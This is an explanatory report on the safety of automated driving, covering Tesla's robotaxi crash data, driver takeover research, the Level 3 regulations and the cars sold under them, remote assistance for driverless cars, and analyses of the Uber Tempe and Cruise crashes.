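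The claim of no injuries conflicts with the injury crash that Motorhead found in Tesla's own filings. Tesla may have used a narrower definition in its report, such as one that excludes crashes in which a remote employee was driving. The report would still be favourable with that crash added, because one injury crash when nine were expected is unlikely to be luck.

The choice of human baseline matters more. Tesla's taxis run from 6 a.m. to midnight, so they would look safer by comparison if the baseline included human driving overnight, when the roads are more dangerous. DoNews also lists cities in California, where Motorhead notes that Tesla cannot offer paid driverless rides, so it is somewhat unclear which miles Tesla counted.

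The same doubt applies to Tesla's latest total. On 2 December the company announced that its taxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari points out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the figure may include miles driven with a supervisor.

### The Cybercab

Tesla's fleet now includes the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi without a steering wheel or pedals, which entered service in Austin on 3 September 2026. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) counts eight crashes in its first two months. According to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, four of the cars that crashed were operating as driverless taxis and moving at about 8 km/h (5 mph) or less. The two crashes with reported injuries happened in high-speed trials with a test driver.

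NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's Cybercab on the day the car entered service. The audit covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and examines how Tesla certified that a car without manual controls meets federal vehicle standards (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). It does not assess how well the cars drive.

Crashes like these are easier to judge now than at the start of the year. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that Tesla was withholding its descriptions of the taxi crashes as confidential business information. By November, Motorhead could read at least some of those descriptions. In five crashes, three of them since January, a remote employee had been steering the taxi. Tesla's driverless record therefore includes some driving by people, so it measures the software less directly.

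### Why supervised miles are different

Tesla has far more miles from customers who supervise its Level 2 system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), on roads all over the United States. Those miles measure the system and the human driver together, so they are not good evidence that the system can drive everywhere on its own.

A supervised car crashes through the system's fault only when the system makes a dangerous error and the driver fails to correct it, so the rate of these crashes is the rate of dangerous errors multiplied by the share that drivers miss. According to Fortune, Tesla reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles with its driver assistance engaged in the third quarter of 2025. Suppose every one of those crashes began with a system error. The system then made one dangerous error every 63,600 miles if drivers caught 99% of them, or one every 6,360 miles if they caught 99.9%.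 The crash rate is the same in both cases, but the second system would be ten times as dangerous without a driver.

Drivers also choose when to use the system. Someone who switches it off in heavy rain, or takes over before an awkward junction, removes the hardest miles from its record. Relying on drivers to supervise can also worsen the record if they stop paying attention.

If the more pessimistic reading held for Tesla's taxis, they would have made a crash-causing error every 6,360 miles and crashed more than 300 times in 2 million driverless miles. They reported 24 crashes. Either the system is better than that, or driving in the taxi service's zones and hours is much easier than the driving Tesla's customers do. The taxis also run a modified version of the software.

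Critics can also misread figures from supervised driving. Motorhead counted 414 airbag crashes away from highways in Teslas with driver assistance engaged between January and September 2026, up 186% from the year before, and 536 on highways, up 160%. It links the increase to more city driving, which had risen from 36% to 42% of the miles.

The previous year's crashes and mileage shares imply that a mile in the city was about 25% more likely to end in an airbag crash than a mile on the highway. According to the formula for adding up situations, the shift of 6% of miles from highway to city would then raise the overall rate by only about 1%. Nearly all of the increase must come from more total miles or from a higher crash rate on both kinds of road.

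### Glare, fog and a wall

The most serious official doubts about Tesla's supervised system concern its performance in poor visibility. NHTSA began an investigation on 17 October 2024 after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare and fog. When it upgraded the investigation in March 2026, it had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal.

In its upgraded investigation, an engineering analysis, NHTSA is examining whether the system can detect that its view has deteriorated and alert the driver "with sufficient time to respond" (NHTSA, 2026). Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that the investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles, and that NHTSA found the system failed to warn drivers when common road conditions blinded its cameras. NHTSA also suspects that Tesla has under-reported such crashes. Nine crashes is a small number for so large a fleet, but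 the actual number may be higher if that suspicion is right.

In June 2026, a Tesla using an automated driving feature hit a house in Texas at high speed and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. NHTSA opened a special investigation, according to the Associated Press' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026). The crash alone cannot establish how often the system fails, or whether the system or the driver was at fault.

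Low sun and fog occur in many cities. A system trained on recordings from all over the country can recognize every style of junction and still fail when these conditions obscure its cameras' view. Leaving out the detailed map removes one limit on where a car can go, but not the limits set by weather and light.

### Does learned driving skill generalise?

One argument that a good record carries over is that driving is repetitive. Most of what happens in a new city, such as a car pulling out or a pedestrian stepping off the kerb, has happened many times in the old one. A network that has learned from millions of examples does not need to have seen a particular street to recognise a cyclist on it. A system that relies on its sensors instead of a map also avoids the problem of maps going out of date. Waymo's steady rates across five areas support the general idea, but Waymo uses detailed maps,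 so its results cannot show how a system would do without them.

For systems like Tesla's, the best evidence that a good record carries over is that the company has taken its driverless taxis to several cities within a year, with few reported injuries. But the pooled total doesn't show how each city did. If one of the seven cities contributed 100,000 of the 3.1 million miles, having no injury crashes there would only put an upper bound of 30 per million miles on that city's rate. Much of the driving may well have been in Austin, where Tesla's taxis covered more miles than Waymo's in one week of October. Lambert (2026) reports in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Waymo was still driving seven times as far each week nationally.

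In a fair test, the operator would publish the injury crash rate it expects in a new city before opening there. It would then report that city's miles and crashes separately, along with the software version, and compare the first few million miles with the forecast. Waymo's public data come close to allowing this test after the fact. Tesla would have to break down its totals by city and separate driverless miles from supervised ones.

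Even a successful test in a new city would cover only situations that occur there reasonably often. A system could pass in ten cities and still meet its first ice storm in the eleventh. Tesla has the most to gain from showing that its system can drive anywhere, yet it keeps its driverless taxis within set zones and hours, and plans the same zones for customers' cars in 2027. Permits, remote support and cleaning may explain some of those limits, but the limits also suggest that Tesla does not yet consider its supervised miles across the country enough evidence to remove the driver everywhere.

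## Can the person in the driver's seat be the fallback?

Levels 2 and 3 both depend on the person in the driver's seat, who must be able to notice the system's mistakes without any prompt at Level 2 and respond to a takeover request at Level 3.

| | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| What the person does meanwhile | Watches the road | May read, text or watch a film |
| Who has to notice the problem | The person | The system |
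| Time to respond | Whatever the road allows, sometimes a second or two | Usually about ten seconds |
| How it goes wrong | The person isn't watching, or watches and doesn't act | The request never comes, or the person answers late or badly |

People are bad at watching a machine that seldom fails, so the Level 2 assumption that the driver will supervise constantly is weak for ordinary drivers. The Level 3 assumption that the driver will take over when asked holds for most people most of the time, but a car that relies on it must still be able to respond safely on its own when the driver doesn't.

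### Why it is hard to watch a reliable machine

The classic account, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), predates self-driving cars and covers chemical plants and similar processes, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge argued that engineers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts that the engineers could not automate, including watching for rare failures.

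Bainbridge drew on laboratory studies of vigilance, the ability to keep looking for a signal that seldom comes. Even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to do this monitoring, which raises the problem of who notices when the alarm fails.

Skills also fade without practice. An operator who used to run the plant by hand and now only watches it may be clumsy when taking over, just when something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge thought the most successful automatic systems might therefore need the most operator training, but car makers mostly provide drivers with just an owner's manual.

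Suppose a driver covers 10,000 miles a year with a Level 2 system that makes one dangerous error every 10,000 miles, or about one a year. If the manufacturer makes the system ten times better, the driver encounters about one error a decade and has ten years of evidence that watching is unnecessary. Researchers call the result overtrust, meaning more confidence in a system than its reliability justifies. The total number of crashes may still fall because there are fewer errors to miss, but by less than the improvement in the software would suggest.

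Drivers have more to look at than control-panel operators do, so the half-hour figure may not apply exactly to them. Most drivers can also tell that a car is heading for a parked lorry, whereas Bainbridge's operators could not check a computer's calculations in real time. But her general point has lasted. In a much later review, *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch credits her with predicting problems that went on to cause accidents, and calls the ironies "still unresolved".

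### What drivers do in practice

Researchers from IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent cars to 20 drivers for four weeks. Ten drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 feature that keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead. By the end of the month, these drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as looking at a phone, as at the start. Once used to Pilot Assist, they were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel when using it as when driving manually. The group was small, and taking your hands off the wheel on an empty motorway is not the same as missing a hazard, but the change is consistent with Bainbridge's argument.

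A 2018 test-track study, *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues), tested how drivers respond to a hazard that the automation misses. Drivers spent 30 minutes supervising a car that drove almost perfectly. Then the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed either a stationary car or a rubbish bag in the road, and the automation did not react. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object even though they were looking at it. With a sample this small, the true share could be from about 19% to 39%.

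These drivers had been told about the system's limits, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. They crashed because they expected the car to deal with the object and realized too late that it would not. Making drivers look ahead may therefore not be enough to fix Level 2, because those who crashed were already doing so.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving test car. Uber was developing the car to drive without anyone at the wheel, but during tests an employee sat there to watch the road and intervene, which is the job of a Level 2 driver.

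The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds in its 2019 report:

- 5.6 seconds before impact, the system detected Herzberg. It went on to classify her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never correctly predicted her path.
- 1.2 seconds before impact, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response, to avoid braking for false alarms.
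- 0.2 seconds before impact, the car sounded an alert and began to slow down.
- The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, and braked after it.

The operator had been streaming a television programme on her phone. She spent about a third of the trip looking down, and looked up roughly a second before the crash. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the force of the impact. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

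The NTSB also blamed Uber. The company had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, and had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. It had a camera pointed at its operators but rarely looked at the recordings. The NTSB judged that Uber had no adequate way to deal with automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works.

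The crash shows the risk of designing a system around the assumption that a person will be the last safeguard, though one crash can't show how often trained observers stop watching. Uber's one-second delay made sense only if somebody was watching the road during that second. Waymo and others also test with a specialist at the wheel. A trained employee on a limited shift, with a supervisor who checks the video, is a much better watcher than a car owner on the way home from work.

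### The Autopilot investigation

From August 2021 to April 2024, NHTSA investigated how owners use Tesla's Autopilot, an earlier and simpler Level 2 system than Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The agency opened the investigation after Teslas had run into emergency vehicles parked at the roadside. It reviewed 956 crashes and found patterns in 467. In 211 of those, the front of the Tesla hit another vehicle or an obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In the rest, the car left the road, either because the driver had accidentally switched off the automated steering or because the road was slippery.

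In 59 crashes the hazard was visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for ten seconds or more. Most of the drivers did little or nothing to avoid it. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's checks on drivers were too weak for how much the system let them do.

Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023 and sent them an update with more prominent alerts and a temporary ban for drivers who repeatedly ignored them. When NHTSA closed the investigation, it cited crashes in updated cars and opened a recall query, a review of whether a remedy works. It had announced no outcome by late 2025. Since 2016, the agency has opened nearly 50 special investigations of Tesla crashes involving driver assistance, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026).

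These crashes don't show how often drivers are inattentive, because NHTSA studied only drives that ended in a crash. Its count excludes drivers who noticed the parked fire engine and braked.

### Can a camera keep the driver watching?

Early Level 2 systems checked for a driver by measuring small forces on the steering wheel. A driver can pass that test by resting a hand on the wheel while reading a message. Newer systems point a camera at the driver's face to estimate where the driver is looking.

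Regulators have come to rely on driver monitoring. UN Regulation No. 171, the international rule for advanced Level 2 systems, allows hands-free motorway driving and lane changes initiated by the car, provided the car constantly monitors the driver (S&P Global, 2026). Since July 2026, every new car in the European Union, with or without automation, must also warn a driver who looks away for more than 3.5 seconds at speeds above 50 km/h. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 126 metres in that time.

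A car can act on what its driver-monitoring camera detects. BMW's new Level 2 system stops at red lights and sets off again on green, but BMWBLOG reports that it stays stopped if the camera detects that the driver isn't paying attention. That works well at a traffic light, where waiting does no harm. On a motorway, the car has to warn an inattentive driver, then slow down if the warning fails.

There is fairly good evidence that monitoring changes drivers' behaviour, but little evidence that it prevents crashes. In a 2024 IIHS study, 14 people drove a Tesla for a month and received 3,858 attention warnings in about 12,000 miles with Autopilot engaged, or about one every three miles. They usually responded within about three seconds, and let fewer warnings escalate as the weeks went by. They may have become more attentive, but they may also have learned how little it took to silence the warnings.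 The study tested a steering-wheel check, which is easier to satisfy than a camera.

Ford's BlueCruise uses a camera to monitor the driver. NHTSA has been investigating the system since 2024, after two crashes in which cars using it hit stationary vehicles on motorways at night, killing three people. The agency upgraded the investigation in January 2025. Two crashes are too few to show much about how often the camera succeeds, but a driver can be facing the road and still fail to brake for a dark, stationary car, as some did on the test track.

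The camera's strictness depends on the maker. In December 2025 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that the latest version of Full Self-Driving (Supervised) would let drivers text in some traffic conditions. The system remained at Level 2, so the driver was still supposed to watch for errors. A camera helps catch long glances at a phone and sleeping drivers, but it cannot detect whether a driver who is looking at the road has realized that the car is about to make a mistake.

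### How long does a takeover take?

Level 3 no longer requires constant attention, so researchers study how quickly a person can resume driving. In the usual experiment, a person in a simulator reads or plays a game while the car drives, and then an alert sounds. The takeover time is the time from the alert to the person's first deliberate steering or braking.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 such studies. The studies' average takeover times had a mean of about 2.7 seconds, but they ranged from under one second to almost 20. Zhang and colleagues found that people responded faster when:

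- the situation was more urgent
- they were not holding a device
- they were not looking at some other task
- they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment
- the request came as a sound or a vibration, not just as a light

Age had no consistent effect. A later meta-analysis of 42 papers, *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers’ takeover time*, focuses on tasks other than driving and sorts them by whether they occupy the eyes, ears, hands or mind, because a driver listening to a podcast is in a very different state from one using a laptop.

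These averages are hard to interpret because urgency affects how people respond. People given more time tend to take over more slowly but better. A driver who checks the mirrors first can therefore have a slower response than one who grabs the wheel in alarm. Zhang and colleagues suggest separating people's ability to take over from their motivation to do it quickly.

A driver can also have their hands on the wheel without knowing what is going on around the car. In a 2014 simulator study by Merat and colleagues, drivers who had been looking away when the automation handed over needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. Bainbridge had noticed something similar in factories, where operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. She wrote that someone who has to act at once can use only minimal information. A driver who looks up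 from a film may brake within three seconds without knowing whether there is a motorcycle in the next lane.

Martens and Zhang (2020), who both worked on the meta-analysis, warn in their slides *Transition from automated to manual driving* that it measured how long people took to take over, not how well they did it. They also warn that it used the average time from each experiment, so some people may have taken much longer, and that the collisions come from those outliers.

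### The slow tail

Safety depends less on the average takeover time than on the share of drivers who take over too slowly. Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times vary more when the average is longer, so anything that delays the typical driver delays the slowest ones by more.

Suppose takeover times average 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 2 seconds, and follow a log-normal distribution, a curve with most values at the low end and a long tail of high ones. About 1% of drivers would then take more than 10 seconds. If a more absorbing task doubled the average and standard deviation to 6 and 4 seconds, about 13% would take that long, an increase of more than elevenfold before rounding.

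Real tails may be better or worse than this. In a 2017 simulator experiment by Eriksson and Stanton, 26 drivers received requests to take over with no emergency and no deadline, and took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Some of the slow drivers were surely in no hurry, but volunteers in a simulator also know they are being tested, and few of them fall asleep. An owner who has used a Level 3 system every day for a year without a request may respond differently, and nobody has enough data on such owners.

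General Motors (GM) is studying the problem for a system it plans to sell in 2028. *From ‘hands-free’ to ‘eyes-off’* (St. John and Householder, 2026) describes GM's simulator near Detroit, where hundreds of volunteers have driven while the company recorded their eye movements, heart rate and sweating. GM prefers to distract them with the phone game Candy Crush, because players want a high score and don't like to stop. It measures how many seconds people need to regain full control, and whether the alert came early enough. It also tries to prevent people from taking over when the car is working well.

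### Ten seconds at 130 km/h

UN Regulation No. 157 sets the rules for Level 3 motorway systems in countries that apply it. When the system reaches a limit, it must issue a takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand, and keep driving while it waits for a response. The request must become more insistent within four seconds. If the person still hasn't responded, the car begins to stop itself, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request began, though it may start earlier after a severe failure.

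The regulation also tries to make sure that someone is there to respond to a request to take over. The person must be in the seat with the belt fastened, and the car must keep detecting recent signs that they are awake and available, such as eye movements or use of the controls. If those signs disappear, the car must warn the person and then issue a request.

Regulators chose ten seconds as the minimum wait before the car acts on its own, without a finding that everyone can be ready by then. The faster the car is moving, the farther it travels before it stops. This table uses the top speeds of several systems and assumes that after the ten seconds the car brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the firmest braking that the regulation normally allows for such a stop.

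| Speed | Distance in ten seconds | Further distance to stop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m |
| 95 km/h | 264 m | 87 m | 351 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

At 130 km/h, a car that gives its driver ten seconds to take over must keep driving competently for about 360 metres after it detects a problem. If the problem is the end of the permitted motorway, the system can use the map to detect it well in advance. If it is an object that the sensors first detect 200 metres ahead, the car will reach it in five and a half seconds, before the ten seconds are up. The system has to brake or steer around the object by itself, which is why the regulation requires it to handle imminent collisions without help.

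If a car issues one takeover request per 1,000 miles and people fail to answer 1% of them in time, ten requests would go unanswered every million miles. The human benchmark for ordinary streets in Waymo's cities is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so the car would exceed it if four of those ten requests led to an injury crash, even if it had no other crashes. To keep unanswered requests from causing more than 0.1 injury crashes per million miles, the car would have to handle 99 out of 100 of them safely.

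Better alerts help, but not enough to remove that need. If the system made one request every 1,000 miles and only one request in 1,000 went unanswered, there would be one unanswered request per million miles. A fleet of 100,000 cars that each drove 5,000 miles a year with the system engaged would have 500 unanswered requests a year.

The calculation also leaves out problems the car does not detect. A system that misses a closed lane, as Waymo's did in California, will not alert its user to take over, and the user may be looking at a phone, as the maker allows. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, considers this the main technical difficulty of Level 3. In Reuters' *GM, Honda Among Automakers Pushing Toward Level 3 Eyes-Off Driving* (2026), he says the system has to detect when a person must take over, warn them, and keep driving until they do, for at least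 six seconds and probably much longer. He would prefer Level 4 in a domain large enough to be useful.

### Which Level 3 cars are on sale?

St. John and Householder reported in October 2026 that no passenger car in production had eyes-off technology, and that makers had discontinued the few earlier systems. In April, S&P Global still counted BMW and Mercedes-Benz as selling such systems in very limited numbers, but both companies were already phasing them out.

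| System | Where it works or worked | Top speed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | German motorways | 60 km/h | Dropped from the 7 Series in 2026 |
| Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot | Germany, California and Nevada | 95 km/h in Germany, 40 mph in the US | Paused; a faster successor is planned |
| Changan electric saloon | Named expressways in Chongqing | 50 km/h | Pilot fleet |
| Arcfox electric saloon | Named expressways around Beijing | 80 km/h | Pilot fleet |
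| BYD | Test roads in China | 120 km/h | Testing |
| GM "eyes-off" Super Cruise | United States | Motorway speeds | Planned for 2028 |

BMW introduced its Level 3 system in 2024. It let drivers stop watching the road, but only in slow motorway traffic, and BMWBLOG adds that it did not work in roadworks, at toll plazas, in rain, or in wintry conditions below 3°C. The option cost between about €5,100 and €6,000, depending on the report. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) compares this with BMW's new Level 2 package, which costs €1,450 in the iX3, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h, and is approved in 60 countries. Drivers must keep watching the road with the Level 2 package, but it can help them on nearly every motorway trip.

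BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said that demand was too low for the system to make a profit. The company's position had not changed by November, when *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reported that development continues but that the revised 7 Series comes without Level 3.

Mercedes-Benz gave similar reasons and also cited the difficulty of getting a system certified state by state in America. The next version of its system is meant to work at up to 81 mph (130 km/h). According to WardsAuto, the company's newest Level 2 cars already have suitable sensors and computers, and it mainly needs to add backup systems for steering, braking and power. A Level 2 car doesn't need these backups because the driver is supposed to be ready to take over immediately. A Level 3 car must still be able to steer and brake after a part fails, because the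 driver may be doing something else and need time to take over.

Those backups and the testing are expensive. Developing a Level 3 motorway system can cost up to $1.5 billion, about twice as much as a Level 2 system that also handles city streets, according to a survey by the consultancy McKinsey cited by Reuters. Stellantis, the owner of Fiat and Jeep, shelved its Level 3 programme in 2025. The maker is also more likely to be liable for a crash while a Level 3 system is driving.

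China has moved the other way, though slowly. Its industry ministry approved the first two Level 3 models, a Changan and an Arcfox, in December 2025. China Daily reports that both must stay in a single lane on named roads, and that the Changan works only in traffic jams. Private buyers cannot get them. Caixin Global (2025) describes the first Changan fleet as 46 cars for certified drivers only. The Arcfox fleet had covered more than 150,000 km (about 93,000 miles) by 16 October 2026, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). At the rates supposed above, that distance would have produced about 93 takeover requests, one of them unanswered, which is far too few to measure how reliably people respond. TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026) reports that BYD, China's largest maker of electric cars, now has several vehicles on the road at higher speeds.

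American companies expect Level 3 to sell because it gives drivers back some of their time. GM will start with the Cadillac Escalade IQ in 2028, and Compton (2026) reports in *GM expands ‘eyes-off’ autonomous driving plans to pickups and SUVs* that the company intends to extend the technology to more of its range. Ford plans an eyes-off system for cheaper electric cars in the same year, and Honda has also announced one.

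### The case for Level 3

BMW's and Mercedes-Benz's systems were unprofitable, but neither company gave people's failure to take over as a reason for withdrawing them. Their design addressed much of what the research above found. The systems worked only in a narrow domain, where few surprises could arise. They could detect most of that domain's limits in advance and give an early warning. If nobody responded, the car would stop.

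This argument is convincing in a traffic jam. At 60 km/h a car can stop in about 35 metres, other traffic is slow too, and a stationary car surprises no one. Bainbridge recommended much the same for factories. She wrote that the machine should shut itself down where doing so is simple and cheap, and that the operator's readiness becomes critical only where shutdown is difficult or expensive. If a failure can develop within seconds, she added, the response has to be automatic. If nobody can build a reliable automatic response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought the process should not be built.

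A motorway at 130 km/h is closer to her harder case. The systems planned for 2028 are meant to work there because that is where drivers would pay for them. The same features made the first generation easy to defend and hard to sell. Makers can still prevent the systems from being used in rain, roadworks or darkness, and can give a minute or more of warning where the map allows it, but they cannot count on the driver to respond. The better the car handles a lack of response, the less it matters whether the driver heard the request, and a car that could always handle it safely would no longer be at Level 3.

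## Can remote staff, or stopping the car, be the fallback?

A Level 4 car needs no driver on board, but remote staff answer its requests for help, and field crews fetch it when it cannot move. Under J3016 neither group is the fallback, because a Level 4 system has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. In practice that means stopping, after which the remote staff can help the car set off again. This works well when a single car stops on a quiet street, but badly when a car stops somewhere dangerous or hundreds of cars need help at once.

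### Advice or control

SAE International distinguishes two kinds of remote work. In remote assistance, as in the earlier example of the car stuck at roadworks, a remote person gives advice that the car's own system can follow or reject. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time.

*Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (Hans and Walter, 2025) compares the two approaches for a driverless truck that runs mostly on motorways. A remote driver can take over while the truck is moving and continue for miles where lane markings are missing. A remote assistant can help only with a particular obstacle, and the truck has to stop first, although Waymo's cars can keep driving while they wait for some kinds of advice. But remote driving needs a much better connection, so gaps in the mobile network split its domain into separate parts. The comparison is based on reasoning, not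 trials, and Hans works for Vay, a company that sells remote driving.

### From request to answer

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven American operators how their remote staff work. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied, as did May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. In Waymo's letter, a request goes roughly like this:

1. The car meets something ambiguous and sends a request, sometimes even though it could proceed confidently without help.
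2. Software assigns the request to a free agent with the right certification.
3. The agent answers a question or suggests a path.
4. The driving system checks the advice against current conditions, then follows, delays or rejects it.
5. The agent returns to the pool and takes the next request, from any car.

The exchange takes seconds on average, and the car usually resolves the problem before the answer arrives. In one of Waymo's examples, the car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

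This check does not catch all bad advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out. The car had relied on incorrect information from a remote agent. A system can reject a path that would hit a cyclist it has detected, but it has less basis for rejecting advice about something it was already unsure of.

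### What operators disclose

| Operator | Where the remote staff work | Can they drive the car? | One-way delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | No, but a tool can move a stopped car at 2 mph | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad |
| Tesla | Austin, Palo Alto | Yes, at up to 10 mph | Not given |
| Zoox | United States | No | 333 at worst |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor | No | 100 to 140, 500 at worst |
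| Motional | Las Vegas | No | 300 from the car, 80 to it |
| Nuro | United States | No | 200 |
| Aurora | Coppell (Texas), Pittsburgh | No | Not given |

Waymo said it had never used its 2 mph tool outside training. Tesla described remote driving as a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position. Remote driving carries some risk even at low speed, since a remote employee was steering in five of the Tesla taxi crashes described earlier.

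None of the seven companies would say how often its cars request help. Waymo withheld the raw number as a trade secret and called it immaterial because its cars resolve most requests themselves. Motional answered in part, saying that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. These percentages show that the mix of problems has changed, but not whether the total has fallen. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate.

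Waymo's staffing figures put an upper limit on how much remote help each trip can get. In February it had about 70 agents on duty at any time, half of them in the Philippines, for more than 3,000 cars and 400,000 paid trips a week. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 705,600 minutes a week, or about 1.8 minutes per trip if they are never idle. The true figure must be lower, because agents spend time waiting for requests and some deal with crashes and the police. Remote staff therefore cannot be driving the cars for most of each trip, though they could handle a short request on every one.

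### How far a car travels while it waits

At 25 mph, a car travels 2.8 metres during a delay of 250 milliseconds. If the delay is the same in both directions, the car travels 5.6 metres while a picture goes to the Philippines and an answer comes back, not counting the agent's thinking time. The last column is based on the assumption that the whole exchange takes ten seconds.

| Speed | Half a second (network delay both ways) | Ten seconds (a complete answer) |
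|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 2.2 m | 45 m |
| 25 mph | 5.6 m | 112 m |
| 65 mph | 14.5 m | 291 m |

Network delay constantly adds to a remote driver's reaction time. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla's 10 mph limit keeps the distance the car travels during the delay short.

Markey's office also considers the longer delay in reaching Waymo's agents in the Philippines a safety risk. This concern seems overstated for remote assistance. At 25 mph, the extra 100 milliseconds each way adds about 2 metres of travel, while the car would cover more than 100 metres during a ten-second exchange. Even an agent in the next street would answer too late to prevent most collisions. Waymo and Zoox say their requests for assistance are not meant to prevent collisions, so the car must keep driving safely, or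 stop, until the answer arrives.

### Remote drivers in Las Vegas

Most research on remote driving has used simulators or closed tracks. Hans, Walter and Adamy (2025), in *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains*, instead used data from Vay's remote drivers on public streets in Las Vegas between August 2023 and October 2024. They counted harsh braking, acceleration and steering, and measured how far each driver travelled per minute.

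The drivers' control of the car improved with experience up to about 600 km. Their speed rose mainly over the first 300 km and levelled off at 21 to 25 km/h (13 to 16 mph) from 400 km. Detailed training on the particular domain worked better than the other kinds the researchers compared.

The results do not show that remote driving is as safe as driving from inside the car, because smooth driving does not guarantee a low crash rate and two of the three researchers work for Vay. But they suggest that an operator cannot quickly hire more remote drivers for an emergency, because new ones need hundreds of kilometres of practice, preferably in the same city.

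### If the connection fails

Remote help could extend a car's domain, for example by letting a person guide it through roadworks it cannot manage alone. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, consider what happens if the connection fails halfway. The person can no longer control the car, and the automated system is outside its domain, where it was not designed to stop safely. The car might hit a worker, or brake so hard that the vehicle behind runs into it.

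Operators usually choose where to allow remote operation based on network quality, but almost no one can guarantee a wireless connection. Brettin and colleagues propose allowing remote operation only where the car can reach an adequate minimal risk condition by itself, using a system built for that purpose. Braking in a straight line would not be enough. Some of the same researchers judged this manoeuvre unsafe in earlier simulations of a car on a city street with another vehicle behind it.

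The proposal is an untested concept with a worked example, but its logic is hard to dispute. By that logic, remote help is also less useful for extending a domain, because to find a safe place to stop among cones and workers, a car has to recognise much of what it would need to recognise to drive through them.

### Where stopping is dangerous

A minimal risk condition is meant to reduce the risk of a crash, but its definition does not require the remaining risk to be acceptable. Brettin and colleagues therefore distinguish it from a "safe state", in which a system poses no unreasonable risk.

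Stopping in a live motorway lane exposes the car to fast traffic from behind. Stopping on a railway crossing is worse, because a train cannot steer around the car. A car that stops in front of an ambulance may be in no danger itself, but it can delay a patient's treatment. In each case the car should usually drive a little farther, but it may have stopped because it could not tell how to.

Such stops can also go unreported. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a comment on the April draft of the UN rules, notes that the draft did not require a report when a car reached the condition in an unsafe place, and did not define an unsafe place. The final rules may differ from that draft.

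### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of an empty Cruise taxi. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the next few seconds from the investigation reports that Cruise commissioned:

- At 0 seconds, the taxi hit her at 18.6 mph. Its system wrongly classified the collision as a side impact.
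- At 1.8 seconds, the taxi stopped with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over.
- Within 5 seconds, remote staff in Arizona had connected to its cameras. It was already moving.
- At 8.8 seconds, it came to rest. It had dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

The taxi stopped when it did because her body made a wheel slip, which the system treated as a fault. Otherwise it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

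Cruise told NHTSA in its recall report that after a collision, its system made the car either pull over or stay where it was, depending on factors such as the location and severity of the impact. Cruise said the taxi should have made an emergency stop, and that a map error contributed to the mistake. The system had not recognised that the taxi was already in the outermost lane.

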